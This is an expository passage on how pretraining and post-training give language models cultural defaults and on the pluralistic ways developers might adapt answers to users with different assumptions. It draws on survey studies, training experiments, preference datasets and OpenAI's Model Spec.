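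Information about the raters is scarce. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) note that OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most human-written preference collections since then lack such a description. GPT-4 was the rater for three of the four chat models they examined. The example answers were 87 percent English in one collection and 99.9 percent English in another.

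Even a slight leaning among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a model has two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, to the question of what a host should do with a wrapped present. If $\pi_0$ is the probability of each answer before preference tuning and $r$ is its score, then the standard method ideally produces new probabilities $\pi$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{\beta (r_a - r_b)},$$

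where a larger $\beta$ allows the model to move further from where it started. If the two answers begin equally likely and "open it now" scores 0.1 higher, a $\beta$ of 10 raises its probability to 73 percent. With a $\beta$ of 50, it rises to 99.3 percent, and the model almost never suggests setting the present aside. Raters who were nearly evenly split can produce a model that isn't.

Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions, which people in seven countries had answered, to compare models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', on a scale where 100 means identical answers. After post-training, the chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Llama 2 already agreed more with Americans than with people in Jordan or China, and the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from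 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The other models showed similar changes, while agreement with Germans and Australians hardly changed relative to agreement with Americans.

Each chat model was trained from the base model it was compared with, so post-training as a whole very likely caused these changes. The comparison can't show whether the raters, their guidelines or the example answers were responsible. One result counts against blaming the raters alone. The reward model for the chat model Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll), but Starling's own preferences among countries stayed close to those of its base model, probably because such questions hardly came up in preference tuning.

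### Before and after, with newer models

These models are several generations old, and later comparisons have less uniform results. *Whose Norms?* also compared base and post-trained models, using scenarios where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's own preference. Post-training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to favor the preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Evidently, post-training does not inherently push models toward individualism, and what a developer puts into it affects the result.

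Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, looked at disagreement within countries. Models received short descriptions of real participants in the World Values Survey, such as a traditional, trusting 68-year-old Catholic man in Australia, and had to predict each person's answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions for each country by the spread of people's real answers, so 1 means the model shows as much disagreement as exists. The figures below follow one model from its base version through three successive stages of post-training:

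| Stage | Five WEIRD countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap appeared after training on the example answers, and later stages did not close it. Some of the base model's spread was probably noise, since it was wider than the spread among people, and the model predicted individual answers slightly less well than always choosing the most common one. But removing noise doesn't explain why Nigerians and Indonesians came out so much more alike than Germans and Americans. Most of the other post-trained models had a similar gap, though models in the Qwen 3.5 family had almost none.

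One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o predicted 1 for every person in every country, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A developer has good reason to want a model to condemn wife-beating, but the task here was to predict what other people had said. A rule about what the model should endorse may have affected its estimates of what people believe. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) makes the related point that training models to be harmless requires someone to decide what counts as harm. None of these studies changed the guidelines while keeping the same raters, so the separate effect of the guidelines is unknown.

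### Changing the examples on purpose

Several teams have run post-training themselves rather than only comparing released models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on each of two popular sets of example answers, then asked them about subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. After training on it, a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The other set, Alpaca, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer and made the model support immigration more often.

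Preference tuning on a standard collection then changed these positions little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in such collections usually express the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built a collection in which the two answers expressed different values, preference tuning could change the model's positions too.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions more finely. They made 11 training sets from survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. When a group supplied more than half of the answers, the model sided with that group more often than its share of the answers, as the formula for preference tuning implies. The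 effect was strong after supervised fine-tuning alone, and weaker when the model reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training set, the model also moved toward the larger group, but less.

This experiment also bears on why Chinese models answer surveys so much like American ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests that some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Liu and colleagues showed that distillation can transmit opinions even when the training material contains no explicit opinion questions, which makes the suggestion more credible. But nobody has shown that this happened with DeepSeek, and it would not explain where the American models got their own leanings.

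Training that makes one perspective the default can also make it harder for users to get another by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions based on Hofstede's six dimensions. They trained copies of three models toward one end of a dimension, for example toward individual choice over the wishes of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Real post-training is never this one-sided, but the result gives one possible reason why naming a society sometimes fails to change a model's advice.

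Pretraining also affects these later stages. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The Llama-based models initially favored words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based models favored words about communion, such as warmth and connection. Training both on the same human preferences narrowed the difference but did not remove it, so the choice of base model can affect what a reward model favors even when the raters are the same.

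Research on bias in general also points to more than one stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed two families of open models through their intermediate versions and found that they acquired bias mostly in early pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the bias measured in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The same may not be true of assumptions about gifts or courtesy, but models' concentration on Japan and the United States as example countries also grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

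### One set of concepts for many languages

A model that has learned an assumption from English text might apply it only in English or in every language. This depends partly on how the model represents meaning. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and three colleagues studied this representation in Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90 percent English. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers checked which word it would have produced if it had stopped at each one. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers favored the English word "flower", and the Chinese word ranked first only near the end.

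Wendler and his colleagues interpreted the middle layers as representing concepts in a form that is closer to English words than to Chinese ones but isn't any language. They preferred this to the less careful reading that the model thinks in English. In 2025, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar reported similar results for several newer open models.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) went further by altering the representations. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features were active each time, including ones for smallness and for opposites. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model answer with the word for "cold" in each language, which shows that it uses the shared features to produce its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared features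 across languages more than twice as often as a smaller model did.

An association learned mostly from English text could affect answers in Hindi through shared concepts. This would fit the finding that models' survey answers in Hindi are much closer to Americans' than to Indians', but it is an inference, because the experiments used words like "flower" and "small", on which societies hardly differ. The experiments also don't show that a model has American assumptions, since a concept of "gift" that lies close to the English word could still be linked to bangles in one context and diapers in another.

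The *Nature* study has more direct evidence that opinions can cross between languages. After Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state-coordinated text, its answers about China became more favorable in other languages as well. The effect was largest in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, which share some tokens with it. This suggests that shared concepts alone don't explain how the opinions crossed.

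## Aligning models to users with different assumptions

A 26-year-old woman writes to a chatbot, "My mother wants me to move home and run the family shop. How do I tell her no?" Many Americans would find it obvious that she should explain her decision kindly and stick to it. Elsewhere, a sensible friend might suggest that an uncle raise the matter first, or ask whether the answer really has to be no. Even if a developer had traced every default to its source in training, they would still have to decide which of these replies the model should give.

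That decision is part of alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that the usual training methods fit a model to the average of its raters' preferences, which treats the differences between people as noise. They describe three other aims, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

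### Four ways to answer the same request

A model could give everyone the same answer. This works when someone can verify the answer, or when nearly everyone agrees on it whatever their background. If the model tells everyone to be kind but firm when giving their mother difficult news, its advice is predictable and easy for the developer to check, but it could start a family quarrel for a user whose mother would expect to hear such news from an uncle.

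Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. The woman would read about refusing directly, asking a relative to speak first, offering to help for a year, and going home after all. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. This definition doesn't specify which population. "You owe it to her" might clearly count as reasonable in Lahore but not in Copenhagen. The replies are also long, and a badly chosen range of answers can make a fringe view look respectable.

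Developers can train for this aim directly. In an earlier system, a main model consulted several others, each trained on a particular community's views, and another model merged the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to offer several perspectives by itself.

Steerable pluralism means the model can adapt its answer to a given perspective. If the woman mentions that her family is Ghanaian and that her uncle settles such questions, the model's advice should reflect that. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad perspectives risk stereotyping people or "flattening" their views.

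A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a given population would. This is useful for simulating surveys but works badly for advice. Suppose 70 percent of users would do best to tell their mothers directly and 30 percent to send an uncle. A model that gave the two answers in those proportions, without knowing who was asking, would give the right advice to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent of users. Always recommending the direct approach would be right for 70 percent. A model that matched the population's answers would also repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

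Steering is the best of these approaches for the woman with the shop if the model knows enough about her family. If it doesn't, offering a few options is safer than guessing. The methods below differ mostly in how the model gets the information it needs for steering.

### Naming a culture or asking about the family

Cultural prompting is the easiest method. The user adds a clause such as "my family is from a small town in Ghana", and nobody has to retrain the model. Naming a country usually improves models' survey answers and advice, but a user will only think to mention Ghana if she already suspects that the model's default assumptions differ from hers. The answers then reflect the model's generalizations about Ghanaians, who probably disagree with each other more than those answers suggest.

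The model could instead ask her about the missing assumption, for example, "Would your mother expect to hear this from you?" Her answer is better evidence about her mother than her nationality is. Asking takes the user a little time, so it makes sense when a wrong assumption could do real harm. For a temperature, the model can give both units. Similarly, it can state the assumption behind its advice, as in "If your mother prefers plain speaking, you could tell her yourself; if not, is there someone she listens to?"

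Asking the user also avoids the guesswork in the remedy Miao's team tested for units of measurement, in which the model first infers the user's background. Users can easily notice and correct a wrong guess about temperature, but they may not notice one about what a daughter owes her mother.

### Training on local material

Further training can teach a model a custom it would otherwise miss. It more than doubled Llama 3's success rate with Persian *taarof*, but most customs are not as well documented as that ritual.

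In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) review several attempts to cover more languages and cultures. SeaLLMs are models with continued pretraining on Southeast Asian languages and a vocabulary expanded for them. CultureBank collects descriptions of customs from people's accounts online. CulturePark generates conversations between simulated people from different cultures. Shen and colleagues object that such conversations lack the variety of real ones. The method also risks being circular, since a model that plays a Korean can only supply what it already assumes about Koreans.

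Local material contains local prejudices and goes out of date. Shen and colleagues criticize most of this work for treating culture as a fixed set of facts. Their alternative, CALM ("culturally self-aware language models"), adds several components to an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in the main version.

CALM first turns a text into three sets of numbers, which represent what the text is about, its explicit cultural concepts (such as idioms and titles of respect) and its implicit signals (such as tone, formality and indirectness). Training makes these numbers more similar for texts from the same culture and less similar for texts from different cultures. Small specialized networks then process the two cultural sets and combine them into a profile, $h_{\text{self}}$. CALM uses this profile to generate an instruction, which it places before the text. For a hierarchical setting, the instruction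 might begin "In a hierarchical society, it is customary to...".

Once CALM has an output, it estimates a second profile, $h_{\text{reverse}}$, from that output and calculates how similar the two are:

$$\delta = \cos(h_{\text{self}}, h_{\text{reverse}}).$$

If $\delta$ is below a set threshold, CALM revises the profile and tries again. "Self-awareness" here means this comparison and implies nothing about consciousness.

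| Task | CALM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging statements about customs as true or false (F1 score) | 89.1 | GPT-4: 93.1 |
| Identifying hate speech as raters in five countries do (accuracy) | 83.7 | GPT-4: 78.2 |
| Identifying stereotypes (F1 score) | 85.3 | GPT-4o: 64.8 |

A model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the right cases and wrongly flags few others. On stereotypes, most of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from task-specific training, since BERT, a far smaller and much older model, scored 82.8 after training on the same task.

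Both the design of CALM and the size of its underlying model affect its performance, though Shen and colleagues attribute its gains to the design and not to size. Removing the self-correction loop lowered the score on customs by 3.8 points. CALM scored 76.8 when built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 81.2 on the 14-billion version and 89.1 on the 32-billion version. The main comparison on customs leaves out the unmodified Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't show how much CALM's additions help. The full system needs more than 67 gigabytes of memory to run.

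None of these tasks involves giving advice. A system can recognize a stereotype about mothers and daughters and still give the woman with the shop poor advice. Her message also has no idioms or titles and little else that would reveal her culture, so CALM would have little to build a profile from.

### Asking people in more countries what they prefer

Another approach is to widen the group of people whose preferences shape post-training. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries. Before talking to any model, each person described their values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations, many about controversial subjects, and scored competing answers. Because each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, researchers can study how people disagree instead of only averaging their scores.

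All the participants spoke English, and the coverage is uneven across countries. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalized training, reports census-matched samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States. That leaves an average of roughly a dozen people for each of the other countries, and a group that small, drawn from English speakers on a crowdwork platform, can't represent a country such as Indonesia.

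People who rate a model's replies can choose only among the ones they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the raters' choices can't show that anyone wanted one that affirmed their faith, however many countries the raters come from.

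To find out how common this is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, each with four possible replies. One was a default answer from Llama 3.3, and the researchers chose the other three to express two opposite values and a balance between them. For most requests, these values came from the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression.

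In all five countries, people's choices covered the full range from traditional to secular and from survival-oriented to self-expressive. Zhang's team tested 21 models, and almost all their English answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the models' range. The models' tendency toward secular and self-expressive answers was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

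The 41 percent figure probably overstates how many people the models fail to serve. A participant who chose replies for reasons other than their values would tend to score near the middle of both scales. The models' answers were mostly beyond the middle, so the study would count that person as someone they don't serve. The lean in the models' answers is much better established than the number of people who mind it.

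Collecting more answers from a model is an inefficient way to get one that leans traditional. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently, at least one leaned traditional in only 15 percent of cases on average. If every answer had the same 4 percent chance of leaning that way, four draws would produce at least one with probability $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$, and reaching 60 percent would take 23 draws. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help either.

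Telling a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values" did help. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes a similar one less likely. At least one answer leaned traditional in 60 percent of cases, and at least one was survival-oriented in 53 percent, up from 30 percent. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

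Varied candidates also made training work better. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models toward each end of the two scales, using questions from PRISM. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the varied answers, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, but not whether people with traditional values would like the answers.

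The team then used this method to build a public collection of human preferences called Community Alignment:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

Community Alignment covers fewer countries in more depth. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same replies. Raters also explained 44 percent of their choices. But the five countries include none in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. The work was also expensive, with raters earning 28 to 90 dollars an hour, and covering 75 countries at the same depth would take more than 50,000 people. Even then, raters could choose only among replies a model had written, which might never include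 the suggestion to send the uncle.

### Guessing a culture from a name or a language

A developer could avoid these drawbacks by having the model infer the user's culture and adapt to it. Shen and colleagues illustrate the need for CALM with an assistant that causes discomfort by recommending beef to a user from Varanasi, a city holy to Hindus. The recommendation might well be a mistake, but Varanasi also has many Muslim residents, and not every Hindu avoids beef. An assistant that silently removed beef for everyone from the city would instead be assuming that none of them eat it.

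Such inferences weaken quickly when they depend on each other. Suppose a user's name implies an 80 percent chance that she grew up in a country where 70 percent of people would want a relative to break the news, and that only 20 percent of people elsewhere would. The chance that she wants a relative to do it is then

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60.$$

The advice resulting from these two steps would be wrong for four users in ten, even though each step looked fairly safe. It would also fail the people who differ most from the stereotype, such as a woman who left home because she disagreed with what her neighbors expected of daughters.

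Adapting answers to a user's name can also make a model unfair. Suppose Emma and Priya grew up on the same street in Leicester and both ask for help wording a refusal. If the model helps Emma but reminds Priya of her duty to her parents, it has given Priya less of what she asked for, and neither would know that the other got different advice. GPT-4o already treated men and women differently when it applied *taarof*.

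Hints are still worth using when a wrong guess would do little harm. A French phone number is a good reason to give a temperature in Celsius, but not to assume anything about the user's mother.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Model Spec has new sections on context, supporting people's own choices, and social norms, and that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

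Under the new principle on norms, the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). If those norms allow several reasonable approaches, and there is reason to think the user would want to compare them, the model should briefly explain the trade-offs. This is a limited form of Overton pluralism. The principle works best when the setting is clear. The setting is less clear if the woman lives in Toronto and her mother lives in Lahore, because there are two sets of norms, and she may have written because they conflict.

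KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules on context. Under these rules, a model should distinguish what users have told it from what it has inferred, and should not use information just because it is available. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. A model that followed these rules would not lecture Priya about duty because of her name.

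*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, or say that she might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction that she will have second thoughts as her decision. In family advice, it could therefore mention that a blunt refusal might hurt the user's mother and then help the user write it.

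Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Even if its rules about names and norms are good, researchers would have to test separately whether ChatGPT obeys them.

The revision also removed most of the instructions on style, including one to be warm. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI deliberately left such details to users' preferences. But users often don't mention style in their first message, and without a written default, the model's training then determines its tone.

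OpenAI has also consulted the public. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec as it then stood. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The agreement is reassuring about the general principles, but someone can approve of a rule about respecting users' choices and still think a daughter shouldn't refuse her mother in a text message.

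Anthropic calls its equivalent of the Spec a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with Claude's character and virtue. Appealing to good character doesn't avoid the problem of differing assumptions, because societies also differ over what a good person would tell the woman with the shop.

### Whether less WEIRD answers threaten human rights

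One argument for changing models' defaults is that the models now serve some users badly. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is trained so heavily toward one perspective that nobody can steer it away, it is of little use to people who don't share that perspective. They also think the diversity of human values is worth preserving for its own sake. The main worry about changing the defaults is that a model with less WEIRD assumptions might also be less committed to equality.

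Zhou and colleagues tested this worry with the five models whose WEIRDness they had measured using the World Values Survey. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM acted as judges and compared each answer with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the judges said so. The judges agreed with human assessments in 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers. These are the percentages of answers that violated at least one article, with the most WEIRD model first:

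| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. These figures are percentage points, and the conclusion holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and a higher rate than BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, under all three regional charters. The survey topics listed in the paper contain 279 questions, so if each counted once, the largest gap under the Universal Declaration would be about ten answers.

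Some of the violations are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges treated this as a violation of political rights, though it is a factual claim that is true in some countries. Other answers are plainly objectionable, but both more and less WEIRD models gave them. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his girlfriend or wife is all the time.

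GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models, and its lower rates may reflect better post-training more than WEIRD values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that making a model less WEIRD makes it less respectful of rights. The survey of people is stronger evidence. In New Zealand, 91 percent said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A developer who trained a model to match each country's average answer would teach it to excuse domestic violence in some countries.

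### Whose view a default represents

A country's average view can also misrepresent many of its people. Nearly a quarter of respondents in Tajikistan rejected wife-beating without exception, and a model tuned to the national average would contradict their view. A woman who asks it for help may well be one of them. Zhou and colleagues note that the survey reflects a country's mainstream opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences vary widely inside every country, so the same problem applies to ordinary requests. Replacing an American majority with a local one can help many people and still leave a local minority worse off.

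Human rights also have support outside the West. Zhou and colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and that other regions have since adopted their own charters. The African charter emphasizes collective rights more, and the Southeast Asian and Arab ones emphasize state sovereignty and local values more, but all of them affirm dignity and equality. A model that refuses to excuse wife-beating when answering in Tajik is therefore applying a standard with support well beyond WEIRD countries. However, governments signed these charters, and their citizens don't always agree with what the charters say.

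Rights also leave most everyday questions open, such as whether a host should open a present in front of the guest or whether an uncle should deliver bad news. A developer can hold a firm line on violence and discrimination and still change the model's default assumption about presents. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into the document that guides a model's training, a method called Constitutional AI, though they expect this to resolve the tension only in part. The hard cases fall between these extremes, for example when a family presses a daughter to marry someone she has barely met. She has a right to refuse, but human rights principles don't cover how she can refuse without losing her family.

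A developer cannot avoid these arguments by making the model neutral, because the model has to answer somehow, and leaving its defaults alone keeps the assumptions it learned from its training data and raters. Sorensen and colleagues concede that even a pluralistic answer may never be completely neutral, though it can be fairer. If a model lists four options for the woman with the shop and invites her to choose, it assumes that the choice is hers, which her mother might dispute. OpenAI makes that assumption openly by naming human agency as one of its five values. There is a good case for it, since the woman is asking for help and will have to live with the result, but it is a moral position that a developer has to defend.
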